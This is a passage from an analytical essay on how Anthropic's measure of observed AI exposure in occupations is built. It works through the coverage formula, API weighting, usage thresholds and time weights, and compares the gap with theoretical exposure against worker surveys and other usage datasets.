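The formula counts all API traffic as automated, on the reasoning that a company using the API has built Claude into its own processes. But according to Steele and Cruz, when Anthropic had Claude classify the August API traffic by the same five patterns, only about 70% was classified as automated. A task with that mix of API traffic and no chats scores 1, but would score 0.85 if the formula used the classification.

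This helps explain why covered tasks have such high scores. The median is 0.91, which corresponds to an automated share of 82%. Chats alone are unlikely to produce that share, because less than half of them were automated in November.

Customer service shows the effect most clearly. A company that builds Claude into its support software sends a request through the API whenever a customer needs an answer, and no service representative has to open a chat. Suppose a support task has 200 work chats, 90 of them automated. Its automated share is 45% and its score is 0.725. Adding 800 automated API observations raises the share to 89% and the score to 0.945. API traffic alone can also bring a task with too few chats up to the threshold.

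Office and administrative tasks, including customer service, grew by three percentage points between August and November, to 13% of API traffic. Anthropic takes this as a sign that businesses are automating routine work such as handling email, processing documents and scheduling. That seems right, but the formula counts observations, not companies, so a few large customers could produce a high score, such as the 70.1% coverage of customer service representatives, even if most employers of these workers have automated nothing.

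### How much time each task takes

According to Mouchel and colleagues, O*NET does not directly record how workers divide their time among tasks, so Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate the time shares they use as weights.

Such estimates are rough. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) compares its own time shares with estimates that McCrory and a colleague obtained by prompting a language model in 2025. The March study may have used those 2025 estimates. Across 16,510 occupation-task pairs, the two sets were positively correlated, but one explained only 24% of the variation in the other. Neither set comes from measuring people at work, so the comparison cannot show which is more accurate.

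Problems with the time weights probably have a limited effect. Steele and Cruz note that the study found its occupation scores were not sensitive to these weights. The weights matter more where one task dominates an occupation, as with data entry keyers.

### An invented job, from counts to coverage

A grants officer at a charity, for example, has five tasks. One of them, writing progress reports, appears in 260 chats and 56 API observations. Only the 140 work chats are counted, along with all the API observations, which gives 196 usable observations. Another occupation has an almost identical task, so each task gets half of these, or 98. The table shows all five tasks after these steps.

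| Task | Share of time | β | Work chats (automated) | API observations | Score | Adds to coverage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft grant applications | 30% | 1 | 300 (120) | 100 | 0.775 | 23.25 |
| Compile spending data | 20% | 0.5 | 50 (30) | 450 | 0.98 | 19.6 |
| Study funders' rules | 10% | 1 | 200 (0) | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Write progress reports | 25% | 1 | 70 (35) | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Visit funded projects | 15% | 0 | 120 (40) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

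For the grant applications, 120 automated chats and 100 API observations account for 220 of 400 uses, or 55%. The task's score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.775, and since it takes 30% of working time, it contributes 23.25 points. Compiling spending data scores almost 1 despite its β of 0.5, because nearly all its use comes through the API. For the task involving funders' rules, people only ask Claude to explain them, so the use is purely augmentative and the task scores 0.5. Project visits have plenty of chats, perhaps about planning the trips, but the 2023 raters gave the task a 0.

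The officer's coverage is about 48%. With equal weights for all five tasks it would be 45%, so the time estimates make little difference here. The threshold of 100 observations has a large effect. If progress reports had two more work chats, one of them automated, the task would reach the threshold and score 0.82, raising coverage to 68%.

The 0.5 for studying the funders' rules is a weight that Massenkoff and McCrory chose for augmentative use. Nobody measured whether Claude did half the studying, so the 48% should not be read as the share of the job that Claude does. Steele and Cruz come close to reading it that way when they interpret a task's score as the fraction of the task that Claude was handling. Yu rightly warns that averages of these scores are neither percentages of workers using AI nor shares of working time automated. In the example, covered tasks take up 60% of the officer's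 time, and Claude may do much or little of the work in them.

The last step combines occupations into groups, weighted by employment. If a group consists of 20,000 grants officers with 48% coverage and 60,000 event organizers with 8%, its coverage is

(20,000 × 48% + 60,000 × 8%) ÷ 80,000 = 18%.

A simple average of the two occupations would be 28%.

### The spread across occupations

Most occupations have very little coverage. Across the 872 occupations that Steele and Cruz matched, the average score is 8%, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12 percentage points. Scores cannot be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the average means that many occupations score near zero and a few score far higher. The highest score in the data is 73%, slightly below the 74.5% reported for programmers, perhaps because Steele and Cruz had to reconcile different lists of occupations.

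Coverage is concentrated in jobs with good working conditions. Yu ranked occupations by 21 O*NET ratings of conditions such as hazards, noise, repetition and lack of control over one's work. Average coverage was 20.5% in the quarter of occupations with the best conditions and 1.2% in the quarter with the worst. Yu weighted tasks equally instead of by time, but that could hardly account for a difference this large.

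The 8% average depends on how the formula treats tasks with little or no use. For their own measure, Steele and Cruz used the August Claude data without the 2023 ratings. They assumed that AI could do 50% to 80% of a task people used Claude for, depending on the amount of use. They lowered this to 40% for 223 tasks where augmentative use clearly dominated, mostly in teaching, counseling and scholarly writing. They gave tasks with no use 5% instead of 0 because they assumed that AI can offer useful tips for almost any work. Before they added ChatGPT data, the average occupation scored 14.5%, nearly twice the March study's average.

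## What the distance between the two figures measures

The two figures for computer and mathematical work use different units, so the gap of 61 percentage points between them is not the share of the work that people could do with AI but don't. The 94% probably counts every feasible task in full. Coverage counts a task in full only if all use of Claude for it is automated, and otherwise gives it as little as half credit.

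If everyone in computer occupations used Claude for every feasible task, but always in augmentative ways, coverage would be half of 94%, or 47%. The chart would still show a gap of 47 points.

Massenkoff and McCrory forecast that the red area will grow to cover the blue. For that to happen, everyone would therefore have to adopt AI and also use it to automate every feasible task. The 2023 raters applied a much lower standard, under which a task could be rated 1 if AI halved the time it took. A programmer who writes code with Claude in half the usual time, checking and revising along the way, meets that standard, yet the task may get only half credit in the measure of actual coverage.

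### Bounds on the 33%

The half weight also hides how much work the covered tasks make up. Let C be the percentage of working time in covered tasks, and let a be the automated share of Claude use on those tasks. Averaging the coverage formula over the whole group gives

33 = C(0.5 + 0.5a).

C is 33% if all the use is automated (a = 1), 66% if all of it is augmentative (a = 0), and 44% if it is split evenly (a = 0.5).

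The gap has two parts. The first, 94 − C, is feasible work without enough recorded Claude use to count. The second, C − 33, is the credit that covered tasks lose through the half weight.

| Automated share of use, a (%) | Working time in covered tasks, C (%) | Feasible but uncovered (points) | Lost to the half weight (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 61 | 0 |
| 76 | 37.5 | 56.5 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 44 | 50 | 11 |
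| 0 | 66 | 28 | 33 |

The 76% row is the best estimate. Mouchel and colleagues matched about 17,000 tasks to Anthropic's file and found that 7.6% had a positive score and the average score across all tasks was 0.067. The average covered task therefore scores 0.067 ÷ 0.076, or 0.88, which corresponds to an automated share of 76%. This average covers all occupations and weights tasks equally, so computer work could differ. Computer work probably isn't much less automated, because debugging is especially common in API traffic, and API traffic counts as fully automated.

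These numbers hold only if the automated share is an average over covered tasks, weighted by working time and employment in the same way as coverage, and follows the study's definition of automation, including its treatment of API traffic. Any error in the time weights carries over to C. The 33% also has to be right. Yanatma's figure of 35.8% would widen the range to between 36% and 72%.

Even the extreme case leaves 28 points of feasible computer work uncovered, so the half weight cannot explain the whole gap. In legal work, where coverage is 20.4%, C could be at most 41%, less than half of the 89% that is feasible. In sales, the upper bound is 54%, close to the 62% that is feasible. The half weight could account for most of that gap, but only if sales use were entirely augmentative, which is unlikely.

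The 0.88 also gives a more realistic ceiling for the red area. If people used Claude for every feasible computer task, with the current mix of automated and augmentative use, coverage would reach only about 83%, leaving a gap of 11 points.

### Why the gap looks too wide

Besides the half weight, three features of the data make AI use look rarer than it is.

The first is that the study counts only Claude use, so a task that people do entirely with ChatGPT scores zero. Claude's data cannot show how much this matters, and scaling up Claude's figures by its market share would not fix it, because people use the two products for different work. Steele and Cruz compared Claude use in August 2025 with ChatGPT use at work from May to July. Creative thinking, working with computers and documenting information ranked high for both. ChatGPT use also ranked very high for making decisions and for getting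 and interpreting information, while Claude use was heavier in advising and teaching. Adding ChatGPT data would therefore bring in new tasks as well as more use of those already counted. C could only rise, and coverage would almost certainly rise too, although a covered task could lose a little of its score if people used ChatGPT for it in more augmentative ways.

The usage threshold removes rare tasks, and their number can be roughly bounded. In the August sample, people used Claude for 2,430 tasks, but only 1,354 tasks have a positive score in the published file. Counting every task with any recorded use would add roughly 1,100 tasks, or 80%, and fewer after removing infeasible tasks and use outside work. The true number of rare tasks may be larger, because the least-used group of tasks averaged 16 observations and the next group had none, which suggests that the public file omits tasks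 that appeared only a few times. Coverage depends on how much working time the missing tasks take up, which these counts don't measure.

The threshold probably lowers measured coverage less for computer occupations than for others. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical work accounts for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use, but 3.4% of US employment. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations. Because computer work generates so much traffic, even fairly obscure programming tasks can reach 100 observations, while a kitchen manager's paperwork may not. Differences in the size of the gap across occupational groups therefore partly reflect who Claude's customers are.

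Finally, the usage sample dates from November 2025, and use has had a year to spread since then. Repeating the calculation on newer samples would show whether and by how much the gap has changed.

Only one of the four causes, the half weight, has a definite size in computer work. It accounts for about 4.5 points of the gap, and never more than 33.

### Why use looks deeper than it is

Other features of the measure exaggerate how much work people do with AI. The most important is that a task counts as covered no matter how few workers use Claude for it. Two tasks that each take up a tenth of an occupation's time can add the same amount to coverage even if 90% of workers use Claude for one and only 1% use it for the other.

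To convert C into time spent on work with Claude, one would have to multiply each task's share of time by the proportion of workers who use Claude for it and by how often those workers do so. For example, if a quarter of the workers who do each covered task used Claude for it every time, a C of 37.5% would mean that work with Claude took up about 9% of the group's working time. The quarter is an invented figure. Surveys of workers can supply the real one, but Claude's traffic cannot, because it contains no information about people who don't use Claude.

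A task can also count as covered without meeting the standard behind the theoretical figure. The 2023 raters looked for a 50% time saving at equal quality, whereas coverage requires only that people use Claude. For a newer index, Mouchel and colleagues repeated their evidence-based rating with seven models. Of 1,288 tasks with a positive coverage score, 159, or 12%, fell into the no-exposure class with the seven ratings weighted equally. Most of these tasks involve some drafting or record-keeping, but other work takes up most of the time. For instance, a physiotherapist who uses Claude to write up a session still has to treat the patient.

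The share was 24% in a second version of the index, which the researchers fitted to Claude use. The 12% figure is the better guide, because the fitting gave half the weight to the most conservative of the seven models. Even the 12% is uncertain, since only 46 tasks got a no-exposure label from all seven models and no outside experts checked the labels.

The formula counts all API traffic as automated, which also overstates coverage, but by a smaller amount that can be estimated. If 45% of chats on covered tasks are automated, as in the app as a whole in November, about 57% of the use on an average covered task must come through the API to bring the overall automated share to 76%. Replacing the formula's 100% with the 70% that Steele and Cruz report for API traffic would lower the automated share to 59%, and coverage of computer work from 33% to about 30%.

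These exaggerations and the features that make the gap look too wide concern different questions, so they do not simply cancel out, and no single correction to the 33% would answer both. The 33% is too low as an estimate of how much computer work consists of tasks that some people already do with AI, but probably too high as an estimate of how much computer work people actually do with AI. It would be right as the second estimate only if nearly everyone used AI for the covered tasks or if use of other products made up the difference.

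### Use outside the blue area

Infeasible tasks always score zero, so coverage leaves out any AI use outside the blue area. This omits at most 6 percentage points for computer work, but it could omit almost all AI use in food preparation, where theoretical exposure is 16.9%.

Only 3% of Claude use falls outside the tasks rated feasible. Massenkoff and McCrory describe the other 97% in their text as a share of the tasks observed, but the caption of the accompanying chart calls it a share of Claude usage. These differ because one task can account for thousands of conversations. The caption is more accurate, since the chart shows how usage divides among the three ratings.

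The 97% is less impressive given how many tasks are in each category. According to Mouchel and colleagues' count, GPT-4 rated about 55% of all O*NET tasks as feasible in 2023, so about 55% of use would fall on feasible tasks even if people spread their use evenly across all tasks. The last column below divides each category's share of use by its share of tasks.

| 2023 rating | Share of tasks (%) | Share of Claude use (%) | Use relative to an even spread |
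|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (LLM alone) | 13.5 | 68 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 (with added software) | 41.4 | 29 | 0.7 |
| 0 (not feasible) | 45.1 | 3 | 0.07 |

Tasks rated 1 receive about seven times as much use per task as tasks rated 0.5. This fits what Eloundou and colleagues wrote in 2023, that building tools on top of LLMs and integrating them into existing systems would take time. Use can differ this much between ratings even though, among feasible tasks, the rating barely predicts which ones are covered, because Claude use is so concentrated. In the August data, 643 tasks account for about nine-tenths of the use that Steele and Cruz list by task. A few popular tasks rated 1, such as correcting software errors, can account for most of the 68%, while the coverage formula counts each of them only once.

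Part of the overlap is also unavoidable, because conversations with a chatbot consist mostly of text and so will mostly match tasks that raters thought suitable for a text-based product. If a plumber asks Claude why a boiler keeps losing pressure, the conversation will probably match a task about diagnosing faults or giving advice, and hardly ever one about fitting pipes.

The result is still evidence for the 2023 ratings. If the raters had missed a large area of work that LLMs do well, more than 3% of use should have fallen there. But the 97% is the share of use that is feasible, while the gap depends on how much of the feasible work sees use. If people used Claude only for debugging, for example, all of its use would fall on feasible tasks, but nearly all feasible work would remain uncovered.

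The 3% may be the more useful number for anyone following the chart over time. If people begin using newer AI systems for work once rated infeasible, this share would rise without affecting coverage, and the rise would mean the blue area had become too small.

### What the robustness check supports

Massenkoff and McCrory's robustness check covers four judgment calls: what values to assign to the 2023 ratings, how much use counts as significant, how to treat rare tasks that resemble popular ones, and how much more weight to give automated use than augmentative use. They ranked occupations under different choices and compared the rankings using the Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical. They call the correlations "exceedingly high."

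This correlation uses only the order of the scores, so it supports the ranking of occupations but not the size of the gap. The size depends partly on the weight given to augmentative use. With C at 37.5% and an automated share of 76%, coverage of computer work is 33% at the study's half weight. It would be 28.5% if augmentative use counted for nothing and 37.5% if it counted in full. Similar shifts across other occupations could leave the ranking almost unchanged.

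The credit for tasks that need added software matters far more. Mouchel and colleagues calculated that average exposure by the 2023 ratings, weighted by US employment, is 15% with no credit for those tasks and 56% with full credit. This choice can therefore almost quadruple the blue area for the whole economy, though Massenkoff and McCrory list it among those that hardly affect their ranking.

The same researchers' index is another example. One version, built from the seven models' unaided ratings, has an average task score of 0.465. Another, with added evidence and fitted to Claude usage, averages 0.257. The two versions correlate almost equally well with the March study's ranking of occupations (Spearman correlations of 0.69 and 0.70). But the first version puts 69 million US workers in occupations with exposure above one half, compared with 30 million for the second.

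The check has limits even as evidence about the ranking. Every version uses the same Claude samples, so a bias in who uses Claude would affect all of them. Occupations such as dishwashing score zero under almost any formula, which keeps the correlation high regardless of how the other occupations rank. Massenkoff and McCrory also found, according to Steele and Cruz, that their occupation scores changed somewhat depending on whether they measured use by detailed task or by broader activity.

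Many occupations can also change category even when two rankings are highly correlated. Yin and Ogut compared rankings of occupations from the first and fifth releases of Claude data, fourteen months apart. The Spearman correlation was 0.85, but 42% of occupations had moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Those rankings used each occupation's share of conversations rather than coverage, and the changes came from new data instead of new formulas. If "exceedingly high" means well above 0.85, fewer occupations would move in the March study. Some movement would still matter, because Massenkoff and McCrory test for employment effects by comparing the quarter of workers with the highest coverage to those with none.

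## How the gap compares with independent measurements

Claude's usage data doesn't cover people who don't use Claude, so an independent check on the gap needs data from workers rather than conversations. In the most detailed check, Bick and colleagues asked a national sample of US workers which of their tasks they do with generative AI. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their jobs, but for 97% of tasks, fewer than half of the people who do the task used AI for it.

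### Asking workers about ten tasks

The questions were part of the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Bick and colleagues first asked about tasks in August 2025 and repeated the questions in November, February and May, reaching nearly 14,000 workers in all.

The survey uses a condensed version of O\*NET's task list, but its roughly 2,000 activities are still too many to ask each worker about. Bick and colleagues therefore asked for each worker's occupation and showed the ten activities rated most important for it in O\*NET. Workers ticked the ones they do, 4.7 on average. Those who use generative AI at work then ticked the ones they regularly use it for.

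The answers give a task-level adoption rate, which is the share of workers doing a given task who use generative AI for it. For example, about 61% of respondents who prepare research reports regularly use AI for that task. The denominator includes people who never use AI.

The respondents come from a commercial panel of about 15 million people, which is not a random sample of the population. Bick and colleagues set quotas and weighted the answers to match the government's labor force survey. Their results also agree with official data on measures they did not adjust for, such as earnings. Their estimates of ChatGPT use agree with those from a survey that recruits people from randomly chosen addresses.

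Figures for single occupations are less reliable, because the published tables include any occupation with at least 20 respondents. With only 20 respondents, sampling error alone can move a rate by about 20 percentage points in either direction. It may partly explain the surprisingly high share of construction equipment operators, 60.7%, who use generative AI at work.

### Widespread but shallow

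Bick and colleagues describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use generative AI, but only 40% of occupations have adoption rates above 50%. Rates are lower for individual tasks. About 43% of tasks have adoption rates above 20%, fewer than 3% are above 50%, and none is above 70%. An occupation can have a high adoption rate even if none of its tasks does, because its workers use AI for different parts of the job.

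The published distribution groups tasks into ten-point bands. Using the midpoint of each band gives an average task-level adoption rate of about 20%, so a randomly chosen worker would have about a one in five chance of regularly using AI for a randomly chosen one of their main tasks.

This allows a rough estimate of the economy-wide gap without Claude data. By the 2023 ratings, AI could feasibly do about 56% of US work if tasks that need added software count in full. Subtracting the 20% leaves a gap of about 36 percentage points. The true gap is somewhat larger, because part of the 20% is AI use on tasks the raters considered infeasible.

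The average occupation's coverage in the March study is 8%. The two measures use different units, but one would expect the survey to find more use because it counts every AI product and has no usage threshold. For the economy as a whole, the study's coverage measure probably makes the gap look too wide.

### Computer occupations

Bick and colleagues found some of the highest adoption rates in computer occupations:

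| Occupation | Workers who use generative AI for their job (%) |
|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3 |
| Information security analysts | 85.4 |
| Network and computer systems administrators | 82.4 |
| Computer programmers | 81.2 |
| Software developers | 78.8 |
| Operations research analysts | 33.0 |

A programmer who uses AI for one task out of ten counts fully toward the 81.2%, so comparing these figures with the 33% coverage of computer and mathematical work does not show that Anthropic missed more than half of the use.

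Task-level adoption rates are a better comparison. They are 59.5% for designing integrated computer systems, 54.6% for designing websites or web applications, and 51.9% for the broader category of designing computer or information systems and applications.

These rates help convert coverage into an estimate of how much computer work people do with AI. The 33% implies that covered tasks take up about 37.5% of the group's working time, but not how many workers use AI for them. Suppose that 55% do. If nobody used AI for the uncovered tasks, the tasks that workers regularly do with AI would take up

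0.55 × 37.5% ≈ 21%

of working time. If instead 55% of workers used AI for every feasible task, the figure would be

0.55 × 94% ≈ 52%.

The gap in computer work would then be between 42 and 73 points, which includes the March study's 61 points. A gap as small as 42 points is unlikely, because the 55% comes from tasks with some of the highest adoption rates in the survey, and many other computing tasks must have lower rates.

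### How well exposure predicts adoption

Bick and colleagues also tested whether exposure scores predict where people use AI. The scores explain 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks. The lower ends of these ranges come from α, the share of tasks that the 2023 raters thought an LLM alone could speed up. (An older score for machine learning, which Bick and colleagues also tested, explains less than 1% across occupations.)

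The 2023 measures predict adoption much better when they include tasks that need added software. Across occupations, β explains 40% of the variation and ζ, which gives these tasks full weight, explains 50%. This supports the raters' judgments, since they had to imagine most of that software. Claude's traffic shows a different pattern, favoring tasks rated 1. Traffic increases with how heavily people use AI for a task, but the survey counts a worker who uses it for a task all day the same as one who uses it briefly but regularly.

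To find exceptions, Bick and colleagues fitted a line that predicts an occupation's AI adoption from its ζ. Clerical occupations fall far below the line. It predicts that 54% of receptionists and information clerks use generative AI, but only 7.6% do. The predicted and actual shares are 61% and 16.8% for medical secretaries, and 51.8% and 18.1% for bank tellers. Possible reasons include privacy rules and fixed procedures.

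Two clerical occupations near the top of the March study's coverage ranking are also well below the line:

| Occupation | Coverage in the March study (%) | Workers who use generative AI for their job (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 74.5 | 81.2 |
| Customer service representatives | 70.1 | 30.1 |
| Data entry keyers | 67.1 | 26.7 |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 64.8 | 78.7 |

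The two columns measure different things, so they don't have to match. The 67.1% coverage for data entry keyers is far higher than the share of them who work with AI. Much of their score comes from one task, and AI use outside the occupation can also count toward it. An accountant who has Claude copy figures from invoices may add to that task's count, and so may a company's software.

Coverage for data entry keyers would also exceed their theoretical exposure under newer ratings. When Mouchel and colleagues had three models re-rate tasks using evidence, the occupation scored between 39% and 52%, compared with 89% in the 2023 ratings. A negative gap makes no sense if coverage is the share of feasible work that people already do with AI, but it can happen when coverage gives nearly full credit to any task with mostly automated use.

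### How chats end up under the wrong task

Bick and colleagues' main criticism of chat logs is about how AI companies sort conversations into tasks. An O\*NET task usually combines a basic activity with its purpose in a particular job. A classifier can identify the activity from the chat but usually has no information about the user's occupation. If an economics professor asks for help analyzing data for a paper, the matching task on O\*NET's list for professors is researching topics in their area of expertise. The classifier may instead assign the chat to a task about analyzing data to identify trends, which is not on that list.

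To measure the effect, Bick and colleagues compared the share of AI use that goes to each of 332 types of activity in their survey and in data from ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The table shows the top activity in each source.

| Activity | Survey (% of AI use) | Claude (%) | ChatGPT (%) | Copilot (%) | Workers whose occupation includes it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents and other writing | 0.1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
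| Designing computer systems and applications | 2.0 | 16.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 11.5 |
| Gathering information from sources | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 23.2 | 6.6 |
| Directing an organization's operations | 4.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.0 |

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit documents, but O\*NET treats editing in most occupations as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract. The editing category therefore includes chats from people in many jobs, and those chats don't count toward the larger tasks those people were working on.

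Across the 332 activities, the correlation between any two of the four sources is below 0.4. The survey's correlation is 0.34 with the Claude chat logs and about 0.1 with each of the ChatGPT and Copilot logs. The correlations among the chat logs are hardly higher, at 0.38 between Claude and ChatGPT and 0.08 between Claude and Copilot.

A few very large activities cause most of this disagreement. A single activity accounts for 61% of the squared differences between the survey and Claude. Spearman correlations, which use only the activities' ranks, are much higher, from 0.35 to 0.69, with 0.57 between the survey and Claude. Merging the 332 activities into nine broad categories raises the ordinary correlation between Claude and ChatGPT to 0.94, and between Claude and the survey to 0.56, but Copilot remains far from the others.

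Even perfect sorting would not turn shares of chats into adoption rates. In Bick and colleagues' framework, the number of chats about a task is

how common the task is × its adoption rate × chats needed each time.

If two tasks are equally common and equally likely to involve AI, but one takes ten chats and the other takes one, the first will look ten times as important. The companies also count differently, since OpenAI classifies single messages, Anthropic classifies whole conversations, and Microsoft can assign one conversation to several activities.

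### What this means for coverage

Bick and colleagues list the March study among the work that relies on these inaccurate classifications. The low correlations overstate the problem for coverage, though, because the coverage measure uses traffic volume mainly to check whether a task reaches the usage threshold. The comparison also uses Anthropic data released in March 2025, which are older than the data behind the 33% figure and contain no API traffic.

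Sorting errors can still push a task below the threshold. When chats that belong to tasks with more specific descriptions are sorted into generic activities, the specific tasks may score zero. That makes the gap look too wide in occupations whose O\*NET tasks describe purposes, such as directing an organization's operations.

Management is probably the clearest case. In the survey, 79.7% of chief executives use generative AI, and directing operations has the largest share of AI use of any activity, but its share in the Claude data is only 0.2%. Anthropic found a similar mismatch in its own survey of Claude users, where managers were 23% of respondents but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. On Bick and colleagues' account, managers may instead be using Claude for management while the classifier labels their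 requests as writing or analysis.

People also use AI for tasks that belong to other jobs. In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI report, Chin and Richmond (2026) found that 43.5% of occupation-specific ChatGPT messages concern a task historically associated with another occupation. These messages are 16.8% of all work-related messages, so occupation-specific messages make up about 39% of the total. Even a classifier that identified every task correctly would therefore give a poor picture of who uses AI if it assigned each task to the occupation O\*NET lists it under.

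Yin and Ogut think the larger problem is who uses each product. They compared ten exposure measures built from Claude and Copilot data, including versions of the March study's measure, with the adoption rates in Bick and colleagues' survey. No measure had a Spearman correlation above 0.41 with the survey rates. They note that Anthropic uses the same classifier for app conversations and API traffic but gets different results from each, which classification errors alone would not easily explain.

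Copilot complicates this account because Yin and Ogut find that its users resemble the US workforce more than Claude's do, yet its task shares fit the survey worst. The poor fit may be partly because the Copilot data date from September 2024.

Their proposed correction, which reweights occupations to match US employment, also has a problem. It moves customer service representatives up 145 places, to the top of the exposure ranking along with office clerks and cashiers. This puts an occupation where 30% of workers use AI above computer programmers, 81% of whom do, although the ranking may be reasonable as a measure of potential effects.

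### What a survey misses

Workers can report only the AI use they know about. If a company's support software answers half of its customers' questions before staff see them, a customer service representative can truthfully say they don't use AI. The 70.1% coverage and the 30.1% adoption rate could then both be right, because API traffic includes work by the software that the survey misses. A representative who loses their job to such software is also no longer counted in the occupation's adoption rate.

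Respondents may also overlook AI built into ordinary programs, such as automatic writing suggestions, so Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound. That is too strong, because respondents may also overstate their use. They decide for themselves what "regularly" means, and someone who once asked ChatGPT about a task may tick it. Others may hide use that their employer forbids. Without records of what the same people did at work, nobody can tell whether the estimates are too high or too low.

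The ten-task limit leaves out a meaningful share of work. The omitted tasks tend to be less central to the job, and AI use in them could be higher or lower. The task questions also don't measure how much of a task AI does, so a lawyer who has AI spell-check a contract and one who has it write the first draft can both tick the same task.

### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying a random sample of Claude users and linked their answers to their use of Claude from mid-May to early June. About 9,700 people remained after Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions in that period.

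Respondents estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today and in 12 months, choosing from five bands that ranged from "almost none" to "nearly all". Anthropic calls the estimate for today reported exposure and compared it with the March study's two measures. Across occupations, reported exposure is higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure, and it tends to rise with both.

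The question was about what AI could do, so the answers don't measure how much respondents use it. A worker may believe that AI could write a whole report and still write it alone. Anthropic comes close to treating the answers as an estimate of the true level of use, somewhere inside the gap, when it concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for".

The answers also don't show that theoretical exposure is too high. Requiring AI to do a task entirely alone is a much stricter standard than requiring it to halve the time a person takes, so a worker could accurately give a low answer to Anthropic's question even if the 2023 raters gave all of the worker's tasks a 1.

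The sample is also far from representative. Computer and mathematical workers make up about 30% of respondents but 4% of US employment, and women make up 12% of the linked sample. The respondents come from many countries, while the two exposure measures describe US occupations. Respondents in high-income countries reported shares about 10 percentage points lower, on average, than those elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that the survey overrepresents people who use AI more, and gives this as one reason for the high answers. Another is that not everyone does every task listed for their occupation.

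Close to six in ten respondents chose a higher band for next year than for today, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do at least most of their work by then. The expected increase is about the same in occupations with high and low exposure. If respondents are right, the 2023 ratings would become too low in occupations where the raters saw little for an LLM to do. However, these forecasts come from people who chose to use Claude, and they concern capability, so the gap could remain even if they all came true.

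### European workers

European evidence has the advantage of random sampling. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. On average, 12% used generative AI at work. The share ranged from under 3% in Bosnia-Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg.

Henseke ranked occupations with a measure based on the same test as the 2023 ratings, which was whether AI could halve the time a task takes. The share of workers using AI rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth to nearly 25% in the most exposed fifth. Exposure helps predict who uses AI, but about three-quarters of workers did not use it even where it should have been most useful. The relationship was about half as strong after Henseke controlled for workers' skills, computer use, employers and industries. The pattern was similar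 when he used the original human ratings.

The interviews predate the Claude data by more than a year, so the 12% should not be compared with the 33%. Later European figures vary with the question asked. Eurostat's 2025 household survey implies that about 15% of people aged 16 to 74 used generative AI for work in the previous three months. In a telephone survey from 2024 and 2025, 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools", a much broader term than generative AI, for work at least once in a year. No single adoption rate should be treated as exact when surveys from roughly the same period differ by a factor of two.

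Henseke's survey measured AI use at work in general, not for particular tasks. It can therefore confirm that adoption falls well short of exposure, but it can't show what share of feasible work is still done without AI.

### Gemini, public chats and coding agents

*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 15 million interactions with Gemini products. According to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, the data are from two weeks in April 2026. Gemini use appeared in 68% of occupations, which account for just over 88% of US employment. In the median occupation with any recorded use, 21% of tasks passed Google's usage threshold.

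Axios' *Google* (2026) reported this as the average worker using AI for 21% of tasks. That is wrong because a task can pass the threshold even if few of the people who do it use Gemini, which is also why coverage is not an adoption rate. The 21% is close to the average task-level adoption rate in Bick and colleagues' survey, but this is a coincidence.

Google's result is more comparable with coverage, and it is higher. In the March study's data, the median occupation has zero coverage. The difference may not reflect growth in AI use, because Google's sample is several months newer, comes from a product with a different user base, and uses a different threshold. In both datasets, use is recorded for only a minority of tasks in the typical occupation.

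*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) found that only 0.4% of occupations had AI use in at least three-quarters of their tasks in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The figure in Anthropic's first study of Claude use was 4%. Such counts depend on who contributed the conversations and how many there are, since rare tasks may never appear in a small collection.

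*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) examines which tasks people hand over to AI agents. It uses about 888,000 public files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each file tells an AI agent how to carry out a task, and the study measures how similar the files' descriptions are to O\*NET tasks. An occupation scores higher if its tasks resemble what people have built agents to do.

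This index's ranking of occupations correlates more strongly with theoretical exposure (Spearman correlation 0.47) than with the March study's coverage (0.26). Lee and colleagues infer that people build agents where AI is capable of the work, whereas casual chat use follows capability less closely. If so, coverage may miss some feasible work that early adopters have already begun to automate.

The evidence for this is weak. Similar wording doesn't show that anyone uses an agent for the task, and the people who publish these files are mostly technically skilled. Coverage is also zero for about half of occupations, so it cannot rank those occupations against each other, which probably lowers the correlation. The index has no absolute scale, so it cannot measure the size of the gap.

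### Where the measures agree

All the sources find more AI use in information work than in manual work. Computer programmers rank near the top in the March study, Bick and colleagues' survey and the GitHub index. Cleaning, repair and food service generally rank near the bottom of the usage data, despite odd results such as the one for construction equipment operators.

The sources that can be compared with theoretical exposure also find that AI is not used for much of the work it could feasibly do. Surveys that count every AI product show this too, so Anthropic's reliance on Claude data cannot fully explain the gap. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the most AI-assisted task is reading documents to gather technical information, and 61.3% of the people who do it get regular help from AI.

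## Why feasible tasks are not done with AI

In Bick and colleagues' survey, almost four in ten people who do even the most AI-assisted task get no regular help from AI. Massenkoff and McCrory name model limits, legal constraints, software requirements and human review as possible obstacles, but do not estimate how much any of these matters. Price and the decisions of workers and managers could also keep people from using AI.

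Stronger models should narrow the gap if most of it comes from unreliable output, but if the main causes are licensing rules or managers' habits, it could stay wide however good the models become.

### Unreliable output

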